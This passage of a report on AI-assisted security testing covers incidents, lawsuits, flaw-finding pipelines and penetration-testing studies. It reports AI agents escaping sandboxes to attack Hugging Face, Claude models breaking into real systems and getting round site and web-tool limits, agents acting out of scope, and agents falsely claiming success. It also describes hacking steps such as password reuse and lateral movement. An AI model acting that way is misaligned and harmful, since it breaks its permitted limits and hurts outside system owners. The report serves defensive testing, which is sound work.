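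OpenAI has some evidence that clear instructions would have helped prevent the Hugging Face break-in. After the break-in, it repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and harness from its commercial coding product, and the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than one-hundredth of its former level. OpenAI changed the instructions and the harness together, so the result doesn't show how much the instructions alone contributed. Even a hundredfold reduction could leave many attacks. If models attacked outside systems in one run in ten before the change, they would do so in one run in a thousand afterwards, and a company that makes 10,000 runs a year should expect about ten such attacks.

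### Anthropic's false instruction and its October report

An agent's instructions can also be wrong. In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking exercises built by an outside partner. The models were told in the prompt that there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection on, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

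Claude's belief in what it was told may not fully explain its actions. To test this, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm, but Anthropic found that it "still took offensive actions". In some of the original incidents, however, the models tried to stop the task.

Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth, a January break-in that staff discovered only in August, when they gathered transcripts for an outside reviewer and found some that the first search had missed. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Anthropic has since built a monitor that works during the run. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the monitor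 blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person when a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access.

The actions that Anthropic reported on 9 October were milder, but they came from a wider range of work, including ordinary internal use of Claude as well as evaluations. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists cases in which Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, obtained data that required a fee or an access token, and got round the limits of its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. A person would have read most of these limits as "keep out", but they did not block Claude from continuing.

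Anthropic identified the cases itself, judged that they had done minimal harm, notified each agency and briefed the White House. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This makes the evaluations much less realistic, since a model that will browse the web for customers now has to be evaluated without live access.

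### California's lawsuit

Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, and it is unclear who should be held responsible for what happened. Computer-crime laws generally depend on what a person knew or intended, and nobody at OpenAI had decided to attack Hugging Face. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and for public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Neither claim requires proof that anyone meant to break in.

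The California Attorney General's Office argues in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and missed or ignored signs that they had got out. It also argues that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, and that other internet users should not have to pay for protection against AI companies' unsafe experiments. The complaint alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) puts the number OpenAI had publicly disclosed at 27.

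Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. The reply may help OpenAI show that its precautions were normal for the industry. It could also weaken OpenAI's defence, because a danger every lab has identified is hard to call unforeseeable.

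The state wants court orders, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. The court orders could matter much more, because they could dictate how OpenAI tests.

No court has yet ruled on any of this, and a bank that tests its own network differs from OpenAI in important ways. For instance, it has probably made fewer public promises about the safety of its experiments. But the argument about foreseeability would easily apply to the bank too. After the incidents of 2026, it could hardly claim that nobody expected an agent to leave its target, and a log showing that staff saw an alert and let the run continue would be strong evidence against the bank.

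### A copy or the live system

The incidents support testing on isolated copies, although OpenAI thought it was doing so. Every service that a copy shares with the rest of the company is a possible way out. Some failures are easy to catch. If anyone had tried to load a public web page from inside Anthropic's exercises, they would have noticed the open connection. The same check would not have revealed the hole in OpenAI's sandbox, which took agents some effort to find.

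Real systems fail in ways their owners don't know about and therefore can't reproduce in a copy, and a copy is out of date as soon as somebody changes the original. For these reasons OpenAI, in its account of the break-in, urges organisations to have their own red-team agents test live systems continuously.

The objection is right about the faults, but it doesn't justify letting an agent roam freely through a hospital's live systems. OpenAI's narrower recommendation is to have agents check invariants, which are statements that should always be true of a system, such as "no machine in the booking network can connect to the records database". An agent can often test an invariant with a harmless connection attempt. The hospital can let an agent attack the copy without restriction, turn each route it finds into an invariant, and check those invariants on the live system every night.

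That still misses routes that exist only in the live system and that nobody has thought to write a rule about. Finding them takes a broader live exercise, in which a person approves each risky step before the agent takes it. Waiting for approval makes the agent slower than a real attacker, so the exercise will underestimate how quickly an intrusion could spread, but for a hospital the added safety is worth it.

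### Checklist for approving a run

1. Every owner of an affected system, suppliers included, has given written permission for these dates and targets.
2. The plan lists the permitted targets and actions and forbids all others.
3. Destructive actions happen only on a copy.
4. The agent's accounts have limited rights and an expiry date.
5. Somebody has tried to reach the internet from inside the test environment, and has checked every shared service for a way out.
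6. The task has a solution within the rules.
7. The logs are complete and out of the agent's reach, and a monitor checks them during the run.
8. A named person on duty can stop the run, and any alert still unexplained after 30 minutes stops it.
9. The team knows whom to call at each outside organisation the agent could plausibly reach.
10. The approval covers this model and this harness only. A more capable one needs a new approval.

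## Testing source code for flaws

Testing source code, the text that programmers write, requires fewer of these precautions than testing a live network. An agent can search an exact copy of a program on a machine with no internet connection, where a crash harms nobody. Handling the results is harder, because AI models now report possible flaws much faster than people can check and repair them. Most of a good testing pipeline therefore consists of checking, ranking and fixing those flaws.

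### The pipeline

In 2023 the US defence research agency DARPA launched the AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams competed to build systems that would find and patch flaws in open-source programs with no human help. The organisers planted a known number of flaws in the programs. In the final, in August 2025, the systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted.

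Two AI companies now run large programmes to find flaws in software in daily use. Under Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 partners early access to Mythos Preview to search their own software. Anthropic also searched open-source projects itself. In June, OpenAI started Patch the Planet with the security firm Trail of Bits. The programme sends engineers who use OpenAI's models to work with open-source maintainers.

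For example, Claude found a flaw in LibreOffice, a free office suite, which Anthropic (2026) lists on a public dashboard of its findings in open-source software. When LibreOffice handles a font in a common format, it stores some of the font's values in an array, a fixed-length row of memory slots. The code checked whether the values would fit, but it compared their number with double the array's length. If the array had 100 slots, a font with 150 values would pass the check, and the last 50 values would overwrite whatever the program kept in the neighbouring memory. An attacker who can control what gets overwritten can sometimes make a program run commands.

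Testing starts with ranking the code by exposure, or how easily an outsider's data can reach it. Code that processes fonts ranks high because a document from a stranger can contain a font, while code that draws menus ranks low. An organisation should also rank the open-source libraries it relies on, since attackers can exploit flaws in those too.

The model then reads the exposed code and proposes a flaw. The proposal has to be specific enough that a test could disprove it. For example, a tester can check the claim that a font with more than 100 values will overrun a particular array, but "the font code looks unsafe" is too vague to check.

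To test it, the model builds a font with 150 values and opens it in a copy of LibreOffice fitted with a sanitizer, a tool that halts a program as soon as it touches memory it shouldn't. If the program halts where the model predicted, the flaw is probably real. Many proposed flaws never reach this stage. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a search of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, in which GPT-5.5-Cyber identified hundreds of issues in more than 30 million lines of code. The model automatically produced 32 working demonstrations, of which 24 gave an ordinary user greater control of the machine and eight leaked protected information. The other issues may also be real, but they still need to be checked.

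A second agent or a person should now reproduce the crash on a fresh copy, using only the font file and the instructions. This catches cases where the first agent altered the program without mentioning it. It also catches bugs that are real but that an attacker can't reach, because the test fed data straight into the font code and skipped an earlier check that would have rejected it in normal use.

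A model may also report the same flaw more than once, because one faulty check can crash a program in several places and the model may treat each crash as a new flaw. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* calls duplicates the easiest of the maintainers' problems to solve technically, because even simple AI tools do well at comparing a new report with the open ones, especially if they look at which lines of code are affected. Duplicates can still go unnoticed on a large scale. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the company's count of reported flaws fell between October and November mainly because many were duplicates of its own other findings.

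Severity is harder to judge, and Trail of Bits reports that models rate everything as critical without guidance. The best remedy it found is project-specific documentation describing what an attacker can be expected to control and what the maintainers count as a vulnerability. Such documentation sharply reduced false reports at pyca, which maintains a widely used Python encryption library. Maintainers can also add an AGENTS.md file that lists the documents AI agents should read.

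The model can then write a patch, ideally one that changes little and comes with a test for the flaw. Another agent should attack the patch before anyone accepts it. In the LibreOffice example, it would try fonts with exactly 100 and 101 values, look for a second route to the same array, and open ordinary documents to see whether anything else had changed. A report that Anthropic's scanner sent to curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, shows the danger of skipping this step. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner*, by curl's lead developer (Stenberg, 2026), the suggested patch would have replaced correct code and introduced the vulnerability that the report warned about.

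The last step is to look for variants, similar mistakes elsewhere. Programmers repeat mistakes and copy code, so one bad length check is a reason to examine the others. Anthropic's dashboard lists a second memory overflow in LibreOffice's handling of the same font format.

### Fuzzing, past flaws and rival implementations

Besides reading code, testers can find candidates by fuzzing, an older method that feeds a program huge numbers of malformed inputs and records the ones that make it fail. Google began running a fuzzing service for open-source projects in 2016. Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017) reported in *OSS-Fuzz* that in its first five months the service processed 10 trillion inputs a day and found more than 1,000 bugs in 47 projects. They considered 264 of the bugs potential vulnerabilities.

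Running a fuzzer needs little intelligence, but setting one up takes skill, because someone has to write a small test program for each part of the software that accepts input and choose starting inputs that get past the first few checks. Trail of Bits asked GPT-5.5-Cyber to find remotely exploitable bugs in zlib, a compression library, without telling it how. The model built a fuzzing lab because it judged that reading such heavily reviewed code would be a poor use of its tokens. In less than a day, it prepared several versions of the library with sanitizers, took starting inputs from the existing tests and wrote test programs for a dozen entry points. One test program simulated an operating system that temporarily could not accept more data, which pushed the library into faulty states that nobody had explored.

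Trail of Bits estimates that the same work would have taken one of its fuzzing experts two to three weeks. The comparison covers the set-up, not how many more flaws the lab finds, but saving weeks of expert work matters to a small project that never had a fuzzing expert.

Past flaws are another source of candidates. Each publicly known vulnerability can get a numbered record, called a CVE, and these records go back decades. Patch the Planet's engineers built a pipeline that extracts the pattern behind each recorded flaw and has an agent look for the same pattern in a new program. If the agent finds something, two automated judges check whether it is a false positive, a further check looks for duplicates, and an engineer confirms what remains. For example, a record of a missing length check in one image reader could lead to the discovery of a missing check in another. The method does not help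 find new kinds of mistakes.

Testers can also compare programs that are meant to do the same thing. For example, libraries that check the certificates websites use to prove their identity should all accept or reject the same ones. If one library accepts a certificate that another rejects, at least one may have a bug. Writing the code to connect the libraries used to be the obstacle, because each expects data in a different form. OpenAI says that its coding agent, Codex, wrote this code and produced useful candidates within days, work that had previously taken weeks or months. Comparing libraries uncovered a flaw in how pyca's library handled a common encryption method, as well as several certificate problems. However, a difference can be harmless if the standard leaves the choice open, and the comparison will miss a bug that both libraries share.

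### What filtering can and can't do

Suppose these methods produce 1,000 candidate reports, of which 200 are real. An automatic filter keeps 90% of the real reports and 5% of the false ones. The maintainer then receives 180 real reports and 40 false ones, so 82% are real, compared with 20% without the filter. The filter also discards reports of 20 real flaws, which an attacker's model might find.

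The same filter does much worse on cleaner code. If only 20 of the 1,000 candidates are real, it passes on 18 real reports and 49 false ones, so just 27% of the reports on the maintainer's list are real. A project that has already fixed its obvious flaws should therefore expect more false reports per real one from the same tool.

Adding a second filter of the same quality to the first example would leave 162 real reports and two false ones, if the two filters make unrelated mistakes. Two judges built on the same model probably make related mistakes, since an argument that gets a false report past one is likely to get it past the other. A test that crashes the program is a better second filter because it doesn't depend on a model's judgment.

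Filtering does not fix flaws, however. If a team confirms 60 flaws a week and can fix 40, its backlog grows by 20 a week and passes 1,000 within a year. If the team confirmed 120 a week while still fixing 40, the backlog would grow four times as fast.

Project Glasswing has a similar problem on a larger scale. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded that by 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects and knew of 97 patches. By 2 November it had reported 5,087 and knew of 629. Between those dates, the number of reported flaws grew by about 150 a week and the number of known patches by about 23. The gap overstates the neglect somewhat, because patches come later than reports and Anthropic can miss unannounced fixes. But patching would have to speed up more than sixfold to keep pace with reporting.

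### How many flaws, out of how many

The November dashboard gives the most detailed public figures on flaws found by AI. They cover flaws of every severity and include findings from Mythos Preview and other Claude models.

| Stage | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates proposed by the models | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | 17% of candidates |
| Confirmed as valid | 6,009 | 94% of those reviewed |
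| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 1,862 after outside review; 3,225 directly |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 71% of those reported |
| Patched | 629 | 12% of those reported |

The 94% figure can't be assumed to hold for all 37,966 candidates, because Anthropic gives priority to the more serious findings, so the reviewed ones are not a random sample. The "valid" category is also broad. It includes flaws that someone had already reported and bugs that the maintainers don't intend to fix, for example because an attacker could not normally reach them.

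Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by late May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They judged 1,587 (91%) to be real flaws, but agreed with the severity rating for only 1,094 (62%). By their assessment, the model overrated the severity of 493 real flaws, about three times the 165 findings that were not real.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier objected that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while withholding the details. He also rejected the claim that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of flaws that nobody has fixed. It now partly addresses the complaint about trust by publishing on its dashboard a code computed from the description of each finding it has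 reported or plans to report. Once the description is published, anyone can recompute the code to confirm that Anthropic has not changed the text, though this does not show that the finding was correct.

In the first week of Patch the Planet, engineers working on 19 projects submitted 64 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, and filed 51 public issues. When Trail of Bits published these figures, maintainers had accepted 37 of the pull requests and closed 19 of the issues with a fix. The figures don't show how many vulnerabilities the team found, because some pull requests added tests or features that maintainers had long wanted, and most of the flaws that the team reported privately are not included.

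By early November the programme covered 72 codebases and had reported 2,055 issues. Trail of Bits had written patches for 679 of them, and maintainers had accepted 472, or 23% of the issues reported. This is nearly double Glasswing's 12%. The rate should be higher for a programme that writes some of the patches itself, but the two programmes also count different kinds of findings and chose different projects. Two-thirds of the issues still had no patch.

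An organisation can fix flaws faster in code that it owns. Anthropic reports that companies used its Claude Security tool, with a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. It attributes the speed largely to companies fixing their own code, without waiting for volunteers.

Google's threat intelligence group studied vulnerabilities that became public. Its *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is changing both how fast people find flaws and which types they find. Mascellino (2026) reports in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* that flaws found with AI are more likely than others to allow remote code execution, which lets an attacker run commands on somebody else's machine over a network. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ меняет поиск уязвимостей*, puts the share of AI-found flaws that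 allow this at half. Researchers tend to point their models at exposed code and to report the worst results first, so the choice of target may explain part of the difference.

Total monthly disclosures also rose, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. These totals include flaws found by people, so the rise does not measure what AI has added. Attackers exploited 141 of the vulnerabilities disclosed in those eight months, already more than the 127 for all of 2025 but well under 1% of the disclosures. A team that treats every finding as equally urgent will therefore spend most of its time on flaws that nobody attacks.

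### Who should check the reports

Many open-source projects have few people available to check reported flaws. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard which found that in 94% of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten developers had written over 90% of the code added in a year. Several maintainers have told Anthropic that they are severely short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux kernel developer, says in ITPro's *Big tech is clamping down on open source ‘AI slop’ reports* that grant money alone will not solve the problem. He wants organised help with sorting and processing the reports.

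Patch the Planet's own engineers reproduce each security finding, compare it with the project's documentation, remove duplicates and correct the severity before the maintainer sees anything. By early November they had also written patches for about a third of the findings. Trail of Bits quotes maintainers who like the result. One says the team found nine new vulnerabilities in four days in a project that had had a security audit the year before and many AI audits since. Another says that other AI reports tend to be right about the bug but "almost always wrong about the security model of our project". Trail of Bits chose these comments for its own website, so they are not a fair sample. Stronger evidence comes from aiohttp, a Python networking library, whose maintainers wrote and merged eight fixes within hours of receiving private reports. Good reports evidently help maintainers who have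 time to act on them.

Expert review takes time, and an attacker with a similar model may find a flaw before it is reviewed. In October, Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had reviewed only about 6,000, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The new service, OSS Scanner, avoids this delay by sending the model's reports to projects without human review. Projects that enrol receive free periodic scans. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026), the service is meant for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

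The curl project enrolled at the end of October. On 5 November its maintainers received 45 claimed vulnerabilities, along with 23 ordinary bugs. The scanner had rated one vulnerability medium and the other 44 low. After several days of work, the maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as no bug at all. The remaining one was the report that had the problem backwards.

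The scanner had found a real problem in 41 of 45 cases (91%), close to the 94% that outside firms reported for Glasswing, but only five (11%) were vulnerabilities by curl's standards. Stenberg considers the reports high in quality but "way too eager" to call things vulnerabilities. About 43% of the vulnerability reports that curl received in 2026 had turned out to be ordinary bugs, compared with 80% of the scanner's. Part of the difference arose because curl had recently raised its bar for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability.

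Stenberg also complains that the reports are far too long, however simple the bug, and that human reporters are still better at keeping them short. Some of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through the report and write the fix. Many of the problems were theoretical, in that no user had ever run into them. On 18 November, eleven of the bugs were still waiting for attention. He is glad to learn about flaws, and thinks somebody else would probably have found and reported these anyway, but he may reconsider taking part if the findings remain this trivial.

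Human review should remain the default, since a few engineers who check reports for many projects save each small project from doing it alone. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a recent pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft checked thousands of raw AI findings and turned them into 99 private reports for six projects. Sending reports unreviewed makes sense when the flaw looks serious, a second agent has reproduced it and the project has people ready to respond. If OSS Scanner had sent curl only the findings it rated medium or higher, the maintainers would have received one report instead of 45. They could have asked for the others when they had time, but they would have learned later about four minor vulnerabilities.

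### Every code change and every new model

Checks on each code change have to be quick and raise few false alarms, or programmers will learn to ignore them. An agent should review the changed lines together with the code that calls them, because a harmless-looking edit can remove a check that other code depends on. The system should also rerun the project's tests, try every input that triggered a past flaw, and briefly fuzz any affected part that accepts outside data. If the change is a security patch, a second agent should attack it.

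Catching a flaw before the code is released is valuable because users never have to install a patch for it. OpenAI's researchers found five exploitable flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' JavaScript code, and developers fixed three of them within days of the faulty code being written. The company's Codex Security tool can scan each change as well as whole codebases. Between March and June, it scanned over 30 million changes in more than 30,000 codebases. People marked over 70,000 of its findings as fixed, while an automatic check counted more than 500,000 as fixed. OpenAI doesn't say how many findings there were in total, so the share that was fixed is unknown.

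When a new model comes out, organisations need to search the whole codebase again, starting from the ranking. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times the number it had found in version 148 with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, but two versions' worth of new code is unlikely to explain a tenfold increase, so most of the flaws were probably already in version 148.

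The new model should also write fresh fuzzing programs, repeat the search for variants and attack old patches. It should retry candidate flaws that an earlier model proposed but couldn't trigger, since the earlier model may have lacked the skill to build the test.

A full search like this produces all its findings at once, so the team should reserve time for repairs before starting it. If the search confirms 500 flaws and the team can fix 40 a week, the repairs will take 12.5 weeks even with no other work. That is more than half the time before an open-weight model is likely to catch up, so the team should start with the flaws in the most exposed code.

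## Testing running networks and the people who defend them

An organisation could remove every flaw from its source code and still be easy to break into. A nurse may reuse a weak password, a technician may keep the administrator's password in a spreadsheet, and a backup account may have rights over every server. Finding these weaknesses requires testing the running network. Such a test can also show how quickly the defenders notice an intruder.

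Some of the best public evidence comes from CBEST, a programme in which important UK financial firms hire testers to attack their live systems under the regulators' supervision. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) summarises 13 of these tests, in which testers used attackers' tactics successfully 469 times. Testers found passwords in spreadsheets and open file shares, accounts with more rights than their users needed, and weak barriers between parts of a network. Some helpdesks barely checked who was calling, and some firms' poorly tuned monitoring made attacks harder to spot early. Unpatched software was one of many weaknesses that helped the testers. The Bank does not say how many of the 13 firms had each weakness.

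Attackers do the most damage when they combine these weaknesses. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) uses the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax as its motivating example. The attackers entered two web servers through a flaw that had been public for two months. On one server they found passwords in plain text, which they used to get into the database servers and copy data from 48 databases. A code test might have found the first flaw, but not the stored passwords.

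### From the first scan to the target

Suppose the hospital from the earlier examples gives its agent one leaked staff password and asks it to reach the fake patient record. The agent first maps the network by listing the machines it can reach and the services they run. It must scan slowly, because a heavy scan can overload fragile equipment. It then tries the leaked password wherever staff log in and gets into a remote-desktop service that doesn't require a second proof of identity.

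The agent now has an ordinary employee's rights on one machine. It looks for a way to gain more and finds a maintenance script that contains the backup account's password. It can use that account to log in to other machines. It maps the network again from each new machine, because an internal machine can often reach services invisible from outside. Eventually it reaches the records server, opens the fake record and stops.

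The hospital could have broken this chain at several points, such as by requiring a second proof of identity or limiting what the backup account can do. It should make both changes, because another intruder might start with a different password or find a different script.

Few security teams could automate all of this at once, so the hospital could build its agent in stages, as Fabian advises, and join the parts later. In the first exercise, an agent might only map the network while people do the rest. In the next, a second agent might search for stored passwords. Working this way lets the team compare each part's results with its own before relying on them.

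Singer and colleagues' system, Incalmo, shows why dividing the work can help. In earlier systems, the model wrote every command itself. It pursued irrelevant tasks, made mistakes in the commands and filled its limited memory with their output. In Incalmo, the model only plans, choosing among five broad tasks such as scanning a network or moving to another machine. Specialised programs carry out these tasks, and others keep track of the network and the machines the agent controls.

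The researchers built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines, each with several critical assets, and gave each system five attempts per network. A system succeeded in a network if it reached at least one critical asset in any attempt. Incalmo, with Claude Sonnet 4 as its planner, succeeded in 37 networks. The best earlier system, using the same model, succeeded in three. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15. When the researchers replaced the five broad tasks with 19 detailed ones, none of ten models succeeded in any of ten networks, so the broad tasks were essential to the result.

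An extortion gang needs only one critical asset, but a hospital wants to know about every route to its critical assets. Incalmo obtained all the critical assets in only nine of the 40 networks. Sometimes the planner took one asset and stopped, although it could have looked up further routes. In the three networks where it failed entirely, it seemed not to account for the fact that a scan from inside can give different results from a scan from outside. Nobody was defending the networks, and they contained only known types of weakness.

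A security team starting today may need less structure than Incalmo provides. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li et al., 2026) tested 13 open-source hacking frameworks and two general-purpose coding agents on the same practice challenges. The coding agents had only short instructions but beat most of the frameworks. The challenges were small and didn't involve whole networks, so the results don't show that Incalmo's structure is unnecessary. Still, a team could reasonably try a good coding agent first and build specialised components for the stages where it fails.

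### Agents against professionals

In *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) reviewed 81 papers and concluded that practice challenges tend to overestimate an agent's ability in the real world. For example, Li, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *APT-Agent*, report an 84% success rate for their system, but they tested it on seven services on one machine that was deliberately made vulnerable for training.

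*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) used a real network instead. Ten professionals and several agents attacked a large university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. Each professional had up to ten hours and a student's access rights. The researchers scored every finding for technical difficulty and severity, and counted only the agents' first ten hours of work.

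One version of ARTEMIS, the researchers' own harness, came second overall and beat nine of the ten professionals. Nine of its 11 reports (82%) were valid, whereas eight of the professionals made no false reports. This version combined several companies' models and cost $59 an hour, about the same as the researchers' figure of $60 for a professional. A version that used only GPT-5 cost $18 an hour, but it came seventh and 55% of its reports were valid. The study's two best-known results, second place and $18 an hour, come from different agents. Both versions used 2025 models, so current agents would probably do better.

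The agents and the professionals missed different things. Eight of the ten professionals found that they could control some Windows machines through a web page that needed no login. ARTEMIS worked with typed commands and struggled with the graphical page, so it reported minor faults in the page's settings and moved on. The professionals gave up on an older server because its encryption was so outdated that their browsers refused to open its page, but both versions of ARTEMIS connected from the command line and broke in.

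ARTEMIS could also follow several leads at once, whereas one professional noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it. When the researchers gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed, it found all of them. It could therefore exploit these flaws but had trouble recognising where to look.

The study provides little evidence about whether ARTEMIS could escape detection, because the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked.

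### People working with a model

A company is likely to give its testers a model to work with. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in a controlled experiment. They paired 40 testers by experience and gave one member of each pair, chosen at random, a coding agent (Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash). Each tester had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a network in which only the outer zone was reachable from outside. The researchers also ran the agent once without a person. They scored each finding from one to eight points according to its severity.

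| | 20 people without a model | 20 people with a model | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings (average) | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Score (average) | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Found a weakness on an internal machine | 3 people | 13 people | No |
| Acted outside the permitted scope | 2 people | 15 people | Yes |
| Out-of-scope actions (total) | 8 | 505 | 73 |

The agent alone produced more findings than the average person with a model, but all its findings were in the outer zone. A team that judged the agent by its number of findings would have rated it highly and learned nothing about the internal network. People with a model reached the internal network much more often. They intervened 1,131 times in total, nearly half the time to tell the model what to do next. A stronger model might not have needed this help, since newer models have crossed whole simulated networks alone in AISI's tests.

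Together, the people without a model still made 16 findings that nobody with a model made, including ten of high severity and one critical. One of them also had the highest individual score in the experiment, 158. Yu and colleagues observed that testers who used the same model tended to follow similar attack paths. A company that gives every tester the same model may therefore leave the same gaps each time.

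The 505 out-of-scope actions are the main argument against relying on a person to supervise the agent. Four people accounted for 87% of them, but most of the others who had a model also went out of scope at least once. Lin and colleagues saw none at the university, where a researcher watched each agent throughout and could stop it, although the network and models also differed. The results are another reason to enforce the limits with network equipment as well as instructions.

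Yu and colleagues also surveyed 167 people with experience of penetration testing. Even if AI could do all the technical work, 85% said they would keep a person involved, most often to control risk. Among those who give the model a whole goal and let it choose the steps, 43% said the model straying beyond safe limits was one of their most frequent problems, compared with 6% of those who use it only for small pieces of work.

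### When an agent wrongly reports success

In the practice challenges that Peng and colleagues used, an attacker proves success by finding a secret piece of text called a flag. Eight of the 13 frameworks reported a false flag at least once, for instance by mistaking similar-looking text for the real flag. Switching to stronger models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, did not eliminate these errors.

On a hospital's network, this mistake could lead the agent to report wrongly that it had reached the patient records and leave the remaining routes untested. The hospital can guard against this by putting a random code in the fake record and having a separate program, which the agent can't see, check the code the agent returns.

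The frameworks also had trouble with longer attacks. Only 17% of attempts combined several flaws into a complete chain. When the target had a publicly known vulnerability, 57% of attempts identified it correctly but failed to produce a working exploit. An agent's failure to break in is therefore weak evidence that a network is safe.

### AISI's search of its own cloud platform

Permission settings largely determine who can reach what on a cloud platform. A setting that looks harmless on its own can open a route for an attacker when combined with others. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes two weeks that staff spent looking for such routes in the institute's own research platform. They attacked a separate copy with the same defences but no real data, simulating an attacker who had an ordinary researcher's access and was trying to reach other people's data.

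The staff tried three methods. They first asked a coding agent to review the platform's source code, including the code that sets up its cloud services. This took the least effort to start and produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many of the flaws were less serious than reported or impossible to exploit. Some were deliberate design choices, and protections elsewhere already covered others. Experienced engineers had to sort through all the reports, so this method took the most staff time.

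For the second method, AISI let an agent attack the running copy by itself. For the third, a security researcher directed the model, approved each action and followed up the most promising leads by hand. Both methods found the same unexpected weakness in how the platform separated its users. An ordinary researcher could combine five steps to get into other users' work and data without those users doing anything. One model found the route for less than £150 in computing, and the whole project used less than £1,000. AISI does not give the cost of staff time, which was probably far higher.

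AISI's engineers could follow the five-step route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. They fixed the weakness, which also existed on the live platform.

The exercise also tested AISI's two alert systems. The basic commercial system reported none of the agent's activity as a security event. The more advanced one detected repeated attempts to take on other accounts' credentials and unexpected network traffic. AISI would not have learned that the basic system missed the attack if it had only collected a list of flaws.

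### Timing the defenders

An alarm helps only if somebody, or something, acts on it in time. Suppose the hospital's security staff don't know about the exercise, and the logs later show this sequence:

| Minutes after the agent's first login | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 | Security software raises an alert about the first machine |
| 15 | Automatic isolation could have disconnected that machine |
| 40 | The agent opens the fake patient record |
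| 55 | An analyst opens the alert |

A report that said only "the hospital detected the attack" would be true and misleading. The useful measurement is the defenders' margin:

*margin = time the agent needs to reach its target − time the defenders need to contain it*

The analyst opened the alert 15 minutes after the agent had reached the record, so the margin was −15 minutes even before counting the time to investigate and respond. Automatic isolation at the 15-minute mark would have stopped the agent with 25 minutes to spare, provided it was still working from the first machine. If it had already gained control of a second machine, isolating the first would not have stopped it, so the test has to record where the agent was at each moment.

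The alert came in plenty of time, but nobody at the hospital opened it for 43 minutes, so better detection software would not have fixed this failure. Fabian warns that agents often finish before an analyst has reviewed the alert, and suggests asking whether defensive measures have to wait for a person's approval. UK authorities have also encouraged financial firms to consider automated defences that can keep pace with AI-driven attacks, according to RegTech Analyst's *Bank, FCA and Treasury set out AI resilience rules* (2026).

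There is some evidence that such defences work. *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration, Automation* (2026) describes tests on a simulated company network, where five automated defenders coordinated with each other and adapted to the attack. Language-model agents working alone struggled to sustain a long attack against them. But the largest of these models had 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), so the result may not apply to today's strongest attackers.

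### What false alarms cost

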